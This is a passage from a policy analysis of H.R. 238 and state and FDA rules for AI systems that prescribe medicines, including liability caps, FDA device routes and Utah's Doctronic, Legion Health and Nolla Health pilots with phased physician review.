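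In return, the act would cap the non-economic damages that patients could recover during the trial period. These damages compensate for harms such as pain rather than for medical bills or lost earnings. Each State would set the amount of the cap. It would protect only companies in substantial compliance with the act, and would not apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or wilful misconduct. Patients of a fully autonomous service would have to be told about the cap beforehand. Utah's agreement with Doctronic contains no such cap.

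Each company with a supervised or autonomous licence would also have to name a medical director, a physician licensed in the State who oversees safety procedures and the rules for when the AI must pass a case to a human. The role would not in itself count as practising medicine on the AI's patients or make the physician automatically liable for what the AI did. A patient could still try to prove that the physician had been negligent in the oversight.

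Proving what went wrong might be difficult. The act would require companies to keep a record of every version of their system for two years, so that the State could replay a decision. But it would exempt components the company cannot access, giving general-purpose large language models from other suppliers as an example. If a company built its prescriber on one of these models, the record could lack the part of the system that made the decision.

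### Bills for and against AI prescribing

In 2026, legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills based on earlier versions of the model act. Neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. Iowa's bill, listed by the Iowa Legislature as House Study Bill 766, proposed the same new type of provider and used similar definitions. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), through which State legislators share model bills, has posted the act as a draft titled *Clinical AI Services Act*. ALEC posts drafts before its members vote on them, so the posting does not mean ALEC has adopted the act.

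Other legislators want only humans to prescribe. In January 2026, State Senator Rachel Ventura of Illinois filed SB 2993, which would stop physicians from leaving prescriptions to AI. According to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, the bill would also create penalties and let the State's licensing department investigate violations. The Assembly's record shows no action on it after February. The ban would apply only to people licensed under the State's Medical Practice Act. It would not cover a technology company that let its AI prescribe with no doctor involved, although the ordinary ban on unlicensed practice would still be an obstacle.

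Texas has already enacted SB 1188, which requires practitioners to review AI output personally before they make a clinical decision, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. In California, AB 1979 would require hospitals, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs a patient's care. The California Nurses Association sponsors the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which covers the text as amended on 2 July, records the board's support.

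The Texas and California measures assume that a human professional makes the decision, so they do not directly address an AI that prescribes on its own. They mainly affect software that drafts or recommends a prescription for a doctor.

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 States by the end of July, according to Manatt Health figures reported by Tanner. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) shows that the new laws mostly concern chatbots, the use of AI by insurers and healthcare providers, and telling people when they are dealing with AI. AI prescribing is not among these themes. A survey of themes could miss a clause in a longer law, but the failures in Idaho and Iowa and Utah's continued use of waivers also suggest that no State has authorized AI prescribing by statute. If Congress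 passed H.R. 238 now, probably no AI would qualify anywhere until a State passed a new statute.

That could change in 2027. On 14 October 2026 the health news outlet STAT reported on how lobbyists and trade groups are trying to shape State rules on medical AI. Nonalgorithmic, citing the report, writes that lobbyists are already organizing campaigns in several States and expects licensing bills in more legislatures in the 2027 sessions. The American Medical Association is also promoting a form of licence, but it would permit an AI to perform a defined task, not to practise medicine.

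*AI's role in healthcare expanding as tech develops* (WisBusiness, 2026) reported that a Wisconsin legislative study committee on AI in health care heard from companies and regulators in September. Anderson told the conference that hospitals should expect a "patchwork" of State rules over the next one to two years. He thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, according to *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026).

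### When the patient and the AI are in different States

A doctor who treats patients by video generally needs a licence in the State where the patient is. H.R. 238 has no equivalent rule for AI. It refers only to "the State involved", which could mean the State of the patient, the pharmacy or the company.

The company's State is the least convincing choice. If it counted, one permissive legislature could authorize an AI for the whole country, and the other States would lose the control the bill appears to give them. The patient's State is the natural choice under licensing law, but section 503(b) regulates dispensing, which happens at the pharmacy. Until a court settled the question, a careful pharmacist would want authorization from both the patient's State and the pharmacy's.

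Utah's agreement avoids some of this by covering only Utah residents and pharmacists with a Utah licence. But if a Utah resident on holiday in Nevada asked Doctronic for a renewal, the agreement would not allow the AI to send it to a pharmacist who held only a Nevada licence. Even if the renewal went to a pharmacy in Utah, Nevada could argue that the company had practised medicine on someone in Nevada, and Utah's promise not to enforce its own rules would be no defence.

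The Cicero Institute's model act would address the problem by having States recognize each other's licences. A State would have to license an AI provider that held an unrestricted authorization in another State, unless the other State's rules protected patients materially less well, the provider was not in good standing, or it sought wider powers than it already had. A provider licensed this way could skip the provisional period. This would spare providers from repeating the trial in every State, but it would give the first State to grant full licences a great deal of influence over the rest.

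GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that some companies are lobbying federal officials for a single national licence to avoid State-by-State approval. Separately, the researchers Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have called on Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. A national licence would not satisfy H.R. 238 as it stands, because the bill accepts only authorization under a State's statute.

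## The second condition: authorization by the FDA

For an AI to qualify as a prescriber under H.R. 238, a State statute must authorize it to prescribe, and the FDA must have "approved, cleared, or authorized" it by one of four routes. Each route has its own section in the main federal statute on medicines: 510(k), 513 and 515 for medical devices, and 564 for emergencies. No company is known to hold such an authorization for an AI that prescribes on its own, and the FDA has not settled how it would evaluate such an AI.

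### The four routes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines what a company must do before selling it. Most low-risk (Class I) devices need no FDA review before sale. An AI sold without that review would not meet the bill's condition, because the FDA would never have cleared it.

Most moderate-risk (Class II) devices go through section 510(k). The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The evidence companies submit varies a good deal. The FDA cleared SmartAdjust, which automates insulin dosing for people with type 2 diabetes, after a study in patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for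 UpDoc, the dose-adjusting product it cleared in December 2025, lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead supplied software tests, a risk analysis and a study of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

The maker of the first AI prescriber would have trouble finding a predicate. It might cite insulin software, but that software adjusts a dose within a doctor's plan, which is a different use from deciding whether a patient should have the drug. Ravi Parikh, a physician at Emory University who develops AI tools for prescribing decisions, told Stewart that predicates were a poor basis for approving such products. He argued that hospitals might use a traditional device on one or two patients a day, but an algorithm on every inpatient.

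Section 513 governs how the FDA classifies devices. It includes the De Novo procedure for new kinds of device that have no suitable predicate but do not need the full scrutiny of Class III. The company must show that the ordinary rules for devices, plus any special controls the FDA writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Those controls might include particular tests or monitoring after sale. Companies usually submit performance tests and often a clinical study. DreaMed Advisor Pro, a program for insulin dosing, took this route in 2018, according to *Cadence Enters TEMPO* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers.

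De Novo would probably suit an AI that renews prescriptions for low-risk drugs. A device authorized through De Novo can serve as a predicate, so competitors could then use section 510(k), perhaps with much less evidence than the first company had to supply.

Section 515, premarket approval, is for high-risk (Class III) devices such as replacement heart valves. The company can't rely on a predicate and must prove that its device is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials. An AI that started patients on blood thinners with no doctor involved would probably need this approval. Parikh would set a similar standard for any AI prescriber. He wants a randomized trial that compares patients who receive drugs on the AI's advice with patients who don't.

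Section 564 covers emergencies. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that an emergency justifies its use. The FDA may then authorize an unapproved product for a serious or life-threatening condition if there is reason to believe that it may work, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. This can require much less evidence than premarket approval. An AI might qualify in a pandemic if there were too few clinicians to prescribe an antiviral in time. But the authorization would end with the emergency declaration, and the AI would then no longer be a practitioner under the bill.

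The bill's list omits the exemption that lets companies test unapproved devices in clinical trials. A company would need evidence that its AI prescribes safely before the AI could count as a prescriber, so it would probably have to run its trials with clinicians signing the prescriptions.

The bill would accept a 510(k) clearance as well as an approval, the FDA's term for authorizing a device under section 515, the most demanding route. The second condition is therefore more lenient than MedPage Today suggested by summarizing it as approval by the FDA.

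Parikh doubted that the condition would protect patients much, calling it "a little bit of a red herring". He said the FDA tends to authorize AI devices based on past data from one or a few hospitals, with fewer patients than in trials of drugs or other devices.

### Authorization for a different use

The FDA authorization that H.R. 238 requires does not have to be for prescribing. UpDoc, for example, is software that adjusts insulin doses, and the FDA did not assess whether it could choose a drug or take on a patient without a clinician. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by typing or talking, and UpDoc calculates the next dose from this plan. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

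If a State passed a statute authorizing UpDoc to prescribe insulin, UpDoc would, on a literal reading of the bill, meet both conditions and become a practitioner, because it already has a 510(k) clearance. The same would be true if the statute named blood-pressure tablets, which have nothing to do with that clearance. Even a tool for reading X-rays could meet the second condition, and then only the State's refusal to authorize it would keep it from prescribing.

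In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) found UpDoc equivalent to its predicate only "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". The company must apply again before it makes a major change to the intended use. If it sold UpDoc as a prescriber without applying again, the device would be adulterated and misbranded under device law.

But that would be the company's offence, and nothing in H.R. 238 makes a prescription invalid because the AI's maker broke device law. A pharmacy that filled the prescription might therefore be acting lawfully. A court could avoid this result by deciding that a product put to a new use is no longer the technology the FDA cleared. I think that is the sensible reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring authorization "for that use".

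Stewart was wrong that the bill requires FDA authorization "for other purposes", but the wording does seem to allow it.

### When software is a medical device

The FDA can clear an AI as a device only if the AI is one. The legal definition covers software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. Congress narrowed it in 2016 by exempting some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), both by law firms, set out the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

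- It does not process medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the agency was adding conditions not in the statute. The new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still applies the ordinary device policies to software for patients.

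A program that warns a doctor about a possible drug interaction and shows its sources could be exempt. An AI that renews a prescription without a doctor would not be, because no professional would be making the decision or checking the AI's reasoning.

Software can still be regulated as a medical device when a doctor must approve what it recommends. HypertensionOS, made by the remote-care company Cadence, proposes starting a blood-pressure drug or changing its dose, and a clinician decides whether to prescribe. In August 2026, the FDA admitted it to a pilot open only to medical devices. Innolitics takes this as strong evidence that the agency considers HypertensionOS a device, and reasons that a specific treatment proposal is closer to an instruction than to a list of options. By that reasoning, Doctronic's system may be a device even while doctors review every renewal.

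The exemption would work against companies under H.R. 238. If a company persuaded the FDA that its AI was not a device, the agency would have nothing to clear, so the AI could not meet the second condition.

### How the FDA might judge an AI prescriber

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It proposes rating each function by how much the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity, from lowest to highest: giving information without directing anyone to act, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy.

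According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the paper gives the example of a device that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat on its own. It would have the highest level of autonomy, but its mistakes might do less harm than those of a device that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA could use the same approach to distinguish an AI that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets from one that starts chemotherapy, which would partly answer Fihn's complaint that the bill is too broad.

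For review before sale, the FDA suggests a "competency" assessment loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A company would first run its product through standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, perhaps by trying the AI on past cases, running it silently alongside clinicians, or having actors play patients. Riskier products might need a full clinical trial.

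Some of these methods would not work well for a chatbot that interviews patients about their prescriptions. Giese, a partner at Innolitics, points out in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) that a chatbot's replies change what the patient says next, so a company cannot test a new version simply by replaying old conversations. Giese expects many such products to need new studies with hundreds of people.

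His main example is a study of an AI therapist made by the company Limbic. The researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The study measured the quality of single sessions, not whether people got better. That limitation would be more serious for an AI that prescribes drugs, because it could interview a patient very well and still miss a failing kidney.

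The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, notes that the agency has offered this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice. For an AI prescriber, some of the evidence about harm would then come from ordinary patients. That might be reasonable for renewing prescriptions for well-understood drugs if the company had to report problems quickly, but it would be much harder to justify for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose.

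None of this is policy yet. The page introducing FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers have raised concerns about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper also does not explain how its risk ratings fit the three existing device classes. A company therefore cannot tell from the FDA paper whether an AI prescriber would need De Novo review or premarket approval.

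Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance came years later. The agency can rule on individual products in the meantime.

### Changes after authorization

A device maker must apply to the FDA again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change falls within a "predetermined change control plan" that the agency has already cleared under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A doctor, by contrast, can change how they prescribe after reading a new guideline without asking a regulator.

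UpDoc's plan allows six kinds of change, including adding newly approved insulins, raising the maximum dose that a clinician can set, and offering the app in Spanish. Every update must pass all the automated tests, and none may alter the core clinical decision-making. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

A similar plan might let an AI prescriber add drugs to its formulary without a new FDA review. Under H.R. 238, a State statute would still have to cover each added drug.

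Generative AI is harder to fit into such a plan because a device maker often builds on another company's model, which that company may update or withdraw. The FDA asks in its discussion paper how device makers could detect and respond to these updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. The device maker would remain responsible for the finished device. Limbic tested its software with four different language models and found that their performance differed much less within the software than when they were used alone. Giese thinks such evidence could support a plan for replacing the underlying model.

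### What the FDA has authorized so far

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. That appears to be the latest official statement, so it does not cover the last months of the year, but the first authorization of an autonomous AI prescriber would have attracted a lot of attention.

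UpDoc comes closest among cleared products because patients can talk to it and it changes their doses. The official count apparently does not class it as a generative AI device, and Giese describes its voice AI as having a limited role. UpDoc also carries out a plan that a clinician has written. The law firm McGuireWoods sees the clearance as a possible path for products that include language models, but expects clinical AI to remain a support tool for clinicians. The firm doubts that the FDA will approve AI to make treatment decisions independently.

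TEMPO, the pilot that admitted HypertensionOS, already lets some products treat patients without authorization. It supports a Medicare programme for people with chronic conditions. Under the pilot, the FDA may agree not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorization while makers collect data on how their devices perform. Dexcom, Cadence, SonderMind and Limbic had joined by the start of September. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses under study.

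A place in TEMPO would not satisfy H.R. 238. The FDA has only agreed not to enforce a requirement against these companies, and has not approved, cleared or authorized their devices for those uses.

### The FDA's position on Utah's pilots

The FDA has neither stopped nor publicly objected to Utah's first AI prescribing pilot. In April 2026, Bressman wrote that the agency had not commented on the pilot and that Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the FDA. In July, Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder.

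The same story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), reported that the FDA had indicated it would take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. The Utah radio station KUER went slightly further when it summarized the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), writing that the agency had "signaled it doesn't plan to intervene". An FDA spokesperson was more guarded and did not promise to leave Utah alone, saying that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central.

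Critics think the FDA should already be involved. Bressman argues that Utah's use of AI meets the definition of a device in the agency's guidance. *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2026), a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that reaches much the same conclusion. The article warns that patients and clinicians will have no "safety assurances" if the FDA ignores this use of AI. Utah's agreement offers no substitute, because it does not require the FDA to be satisfied before the company expands the pilot (The Next Web, 2026).

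In *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions*, Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, argues, like Utah and Doctronic, that renewing prescriptions is practising medicine, which the states normally regulate. He adds that the FDA could choose not to act even if it has the authority, and compares the situation to medical marijuana.

His first reply is not convincing on its own. A State can regulate the practice of medicine while the FDA regulates the tools, as with surgeons and their instruments. UpDoc also does part of a doctor's job when it adjusts insulin, and its maker still went to the FDA. Doctronic's system does not change doses, but it decides whether patients may continue taking any of about 190 drugs. That decision seems to fall within a definition that covers software for treating disease.

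Schiller's second reply is stronger, because agencies often choose not to enforce their rules. But a decision not to enforce gives Doctronic little lasting protection, since a later administration could reverse it. It also would not help the company meet H.R. 238's second condition.

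## Renewals, new prescriptions and the doctor's part in each

H.R. 238 uses the word "prescribe" for several decisions. An AI might renew a drug that a patient already takes, change the dose, or choose a drug for someone who has never taken it. Renewing is usually the safest, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has taken the drug for a while. With a new prescription, nobody knows how the patient will react, and the diagnosis may be wrong.

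How closely a doctor checks the AI is a separate matter. A doctor might approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy, review each one afterwards, check a sample, or review none. A company could fairly call any of the first three physician oversight, but only a doctor who reviews a bad prescription beforehand can stop it from reaching the pharmacy.

An AI that met both of the bill's conditions could start a patient on a new drug with no doctor involved, unless the State's statute ruled that out. Utah has been more cautious. A doctor approves every case at first in each of its prescribing pilots, and all but one cover only renewals. The AI cannot change a dose in any of the renewal pilots.

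### One patient's renewal

The Utah Department of Commerce published Doctronic's agreement, which includes a step-by-step protocol. Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, and has used her last refill. She creates a free account on Doctronic's website and asks for a renewal. Before continuing, the company must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how to complain to the State, and she must acknowledge this.

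An outside company then confirms her identity, partly to stop people from opening several accounts to collect extra supplies. Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details and compares the name with her verified identity. If it cannot read the label or match the name, under the protocol she gets an email address for technical support, whereas most other problems in the process go to a clinician. This is a weak point for a patient with a smudged label and no tablets left.

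The software then checks Surescripts, a network that carries prescriptions between clinicians and pharmacies, for a more recent prescription. If her doctor had doubled her dose last month, the old bottle would show the wrong dose, and the case would go to a clinician licensed in Utah.

Only now does the medical interview begin. It has eight parts:

1. The drug's exact name, the dose, how often she takes it and how.
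2. The condition it treats.
3. Whether it is working.
4. New side effects.
5. Other drugs and supplements that might interact with it.
6. Recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she should have.
7. Allergies.
8. Symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

Several of these questions are important for lisinopril. The drug often causes a dry cough, can harm the kidneys when taken with regular ibuprofen, and can injure a fetus. An AI could find out about a cough, ibuprofen use or pregnancy by asking, provided the patient answers accurately.

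The woman may know that she had a blood test but not that her potassium was too high. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), note that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write.

If the patient's answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and the prescription goes to the pharmacy she has chosen. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor has to approve the renewal before it is sent. The AI escalates a case to a doctor if it is complicated or raises a safety concern, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

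A patient can renew this way only a limited number of times before she must see a clinician in person or by video. The limit can vary by drug, and the protocol doesn't specify a number.

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI does not clear. The company said the fee covered identity checks and the retrieval of medical records. This seems to conflict with the protocol, in which Doctronic promised to pay for the identity checks itself.

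### What is on the list

The formulary in the signed agreement has 192 entries. News reports give slightly different totals, such as 191 in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the State has since removed two drugs, which would leave 190.

One of the two is flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. The other is butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache remedy. The Utah Department of Commerce tells the public that the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances", but barbiturates can be habit-forming, so butalbital probably should not have been on the list.

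Most of the remaining drugs treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The formulary also includes contraceptives, ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes painkillers as excluded, along with injectable drugs and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the only painkillers the formulary leaves out are opioids.

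A renewal can be trivial or serious, depending on the drug. The list includes vitamin D and melatonin, which anyone can buy without a prescription. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Too much of either can cause severe bleeding, too little can allow a stroke, and the right dose depends partly on how well the patient's kidneys work. Nonalgorithmic points out that levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, also need blood tests to be used safely.

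Doctronic argued in its proposal to the State that routine refills are lower-risk and so deserve lighter regulation. That argument is reasonable for much of the drug list, but not for the blood thinners.

The State describes the pilot as renewing prescriptions for "specific chronic conditions", yet the formulary includes some odd entries for a renewal programme, such as benzonatate, a cough suppressant, and loperamide, for diarrhoea. A patient who needs another 30 days of cough medicine should probably have a chest examination.

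### How the doctor's part shrinks

Under the agreement as signed, a Utah-licensed physician reviews the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after any prescription has been sent. From then on they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a closer look at escalated cases every quarter and at the whole system every year.

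Autonomous prescribing therefore begins in the second phase, even though a doctor still reads every case. The woman may already be taking the tablets when the doctor reads her file. The review is still useful because the doctor could telephone her, but its value depends on how soon it happens. The State promised review "soon after the prescription is issued" (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), but the protocol sets no deadline.

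In the third phase, doctors would read at most 10 of every 100 renewals unless something else drew attention to the rest. Sampling can show whether the system often makes a particular kind of mistake, but it does little for the individual patient. With monthly reviews, a patient might finish a 30-day supply before a doctor saw the case, if a doctor ever did.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that prescriptions in every pilot still go out under the licence of a human physician, who approves them "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. In the third phase, the doctor named on the prescription may therefore know nothing about the patient.

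The state office has changed the contract so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The original contract counted 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics had already reported in January that the threshold was 250 decisions in each drug class. The change is an improvement because, under the old count, Doctronic could have passed the first phase almost entirely on blood-pressure tablets and then renewed antidepressants without a doctor reviewing them first.

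### Where Doctronic's pilot stands

State officials launched the pilot in December 2025, according to Axios. It was in its first phase in April 2026 and, as Tanner reported, was still in that phase in early November. There is no public sign that any group of drugs has moved beyond it since. As far as outsiders can tell, a doctor has approved every renewal so far.

Low volume explains at least part of the delay. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, but the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures that Nonalgorithmic cites from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold, at most two groups of drugs could have reached 250 by the end of September.

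The formulary has nine drug classes. If each class counts as a group, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 reviewed renewals before the whole list can leave the first phase. At the pace of those nine months, that would take nearly three years, and longer for classes with few patients, such as eye drugs. The pilot would have to end by October 2028 even if the State grants both 12-month extensions.

It is unclear whether the State has granted the first of these. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the first term runs from October 2025 to October 2026 and that any continuation is "a decision this office has to make rather than an automatic renewal". The office does not appear to have announced a decision.

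Doctronic seems to have kept operating, since Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available on 19 November. The most likely explanation is that the State extended the agreement without announcing it. If it did not, Doctronic has been operating without the State's promise not to enforce its licensing rules.

In its guidance, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it expects companies to tell the public which phase a pilot is in, when it changed phase, and what results justified the change.

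### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

Legion Health's pilot covers a much narrower set of drugs. Its AI renews maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose, or renew benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence), antipsychotics or any controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents the pilot as a response to a shortage of mental health care that leaves up to 500,000 Utah residents without adequate access.

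The AI must pass the case to a human clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, some of whom have been misdiagnosed with depression.

Legion's phases follow the same pattern as Doctronic's, but with pass marks. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must be above 98 percent, which allows four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after they go to the pharmacy, with a required rate above 99 percent, which allows nine. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. The stricter mark makes sense in the second phase because a mistake found then has already reached the patient.

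Doctronic's protocol also makes the agreement rate a benchmark but sets no minimum for it, so the office would have to decide whether, say, 95 percent was high enough.

In one respect, an AI may be better suited to Legion's task than to much of Doctronic's. A psychiatrist deciding whether to continue an SSRI relies mostly on what the patient reports, and an AI can ask the same questions, whereas a decision about a thyroid drug depends on a blood test. But a psychiatrist also notices how a patient looks and speaks. A patient who fears losing a prescription may also hide suicidal thoughts from either the psychiatrist or the AI.

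Doctronic and Legion both cover sertraline, fluoxetine and several other antidepressants, so a Utah patient could try to renew the same tablet through either company. Legion has specific stops for mania and suicidal thoughts, while Doctronic's protocol refers more generally to clinical complexity, conflicting information and possible complications. Doctronic's software may well screen for the same dangers, but the company's contract does not list them.

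It is not publicly clear which phase Legion has reached.

### Initial prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot goes further than the others because its AI can write an initial prescription. Adults in Utah can use the Nolla Derm app to get a first prescription or a refill for acne without visiting a doctor. The company launched the pilot in September 2026 and will run it until 5 October 2027, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), an article on ASCO AI in Oncology, a news site about AI in cancer care.

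The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical information to choose from treatment plans approved in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits it to low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral drugs, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The system must block or escalate cases in which the patient is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a medical reason to avoid the treatment.

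These limits make a mistake much less dangerous, but the AI still has to make a diagnosis. Rosacea can look like acne, and tretinoin may irritate it. Unlike an AI that renews lisinopril, Nolla's can't rely on an earlier doctor's judgement.

A doctor is therefore more important here, at least at the start. ASCO AI in Oncology reports three stages of oversight. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

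The State describes a somewhat different arrangement for such pilots. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Reviews are then weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third, less frequent than in the news report, and the third-stage sample must be at least 10 percent. The State may be describing its general model while the news report gives Nolla's own terms. In both versions, a doctor must approve each first-stage prescription before it goes out.

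Under the State's model, a company needs an agreement rate of at least 95 percent and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" to leave the first stage. Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients, so either its own agreement requires fewer cases or repeat prescriptions count as separate cases.

The required rate is lower than Legion's, even though an initial prescription is usually the riskier decision. The lower rate is defensible because the wrong acne cream is unlikely to do lasting harm, and two good dermatologists might choose different creams for the same patient, so some disagreement does not mean the AI was wrong. Missed hard stops, such as prescribing to a pregnant patient, are more serious, and none are allowed.

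The State also requires companies running pilots like Nolla's to report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. Autonomous prescribing then stops, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises familiar questions about federal law, including whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA review before launch. It probably is, because it relies on photographs and the exemption for clinicians' software does not cover image processing.

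Nolla is presumably still in its first stage as of December 2026, since the pilot is about two months old and no change has been reported.

### The pilots side by side

The State approved two other pilots at about the same time as Nolla's. August AI, a health companion app, will handle routine renewals. Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy, and will not prescribe drugs. Neither had begun by 8 October. Vaidya reported that both could eventually run without human review.

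| Pilot | What the AI may decide | Doctor's part at first | Doctor's part later | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Approves every renewal | Reads every renewal afterwards, then 5–10% a month | In first phase in early November; no extension announced |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs | Approves every renewal | Reads every renewal afterwards, then a monthly sample | Phase not publicly clear |
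| Nolla Health | Initial prescriptions and refills for acne | Approves every prescription | Reads prescriptions afterwards, then a sample | Presumably in first stage |
| August AI | Routine renewals | Approves every renewal | AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist | Not begun as of 8 October |

### Is a renewal routine?

Doctronic based its case to the State on the claim that most renewals are routine. The company wrote that clinicians often renew a prescription either without contacting the patient or after asking a standard set of questions. It argued that software could do the same and free doctors for harder work.

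The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) rejected this in its April letter, writing that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new interactions. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that "just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now."

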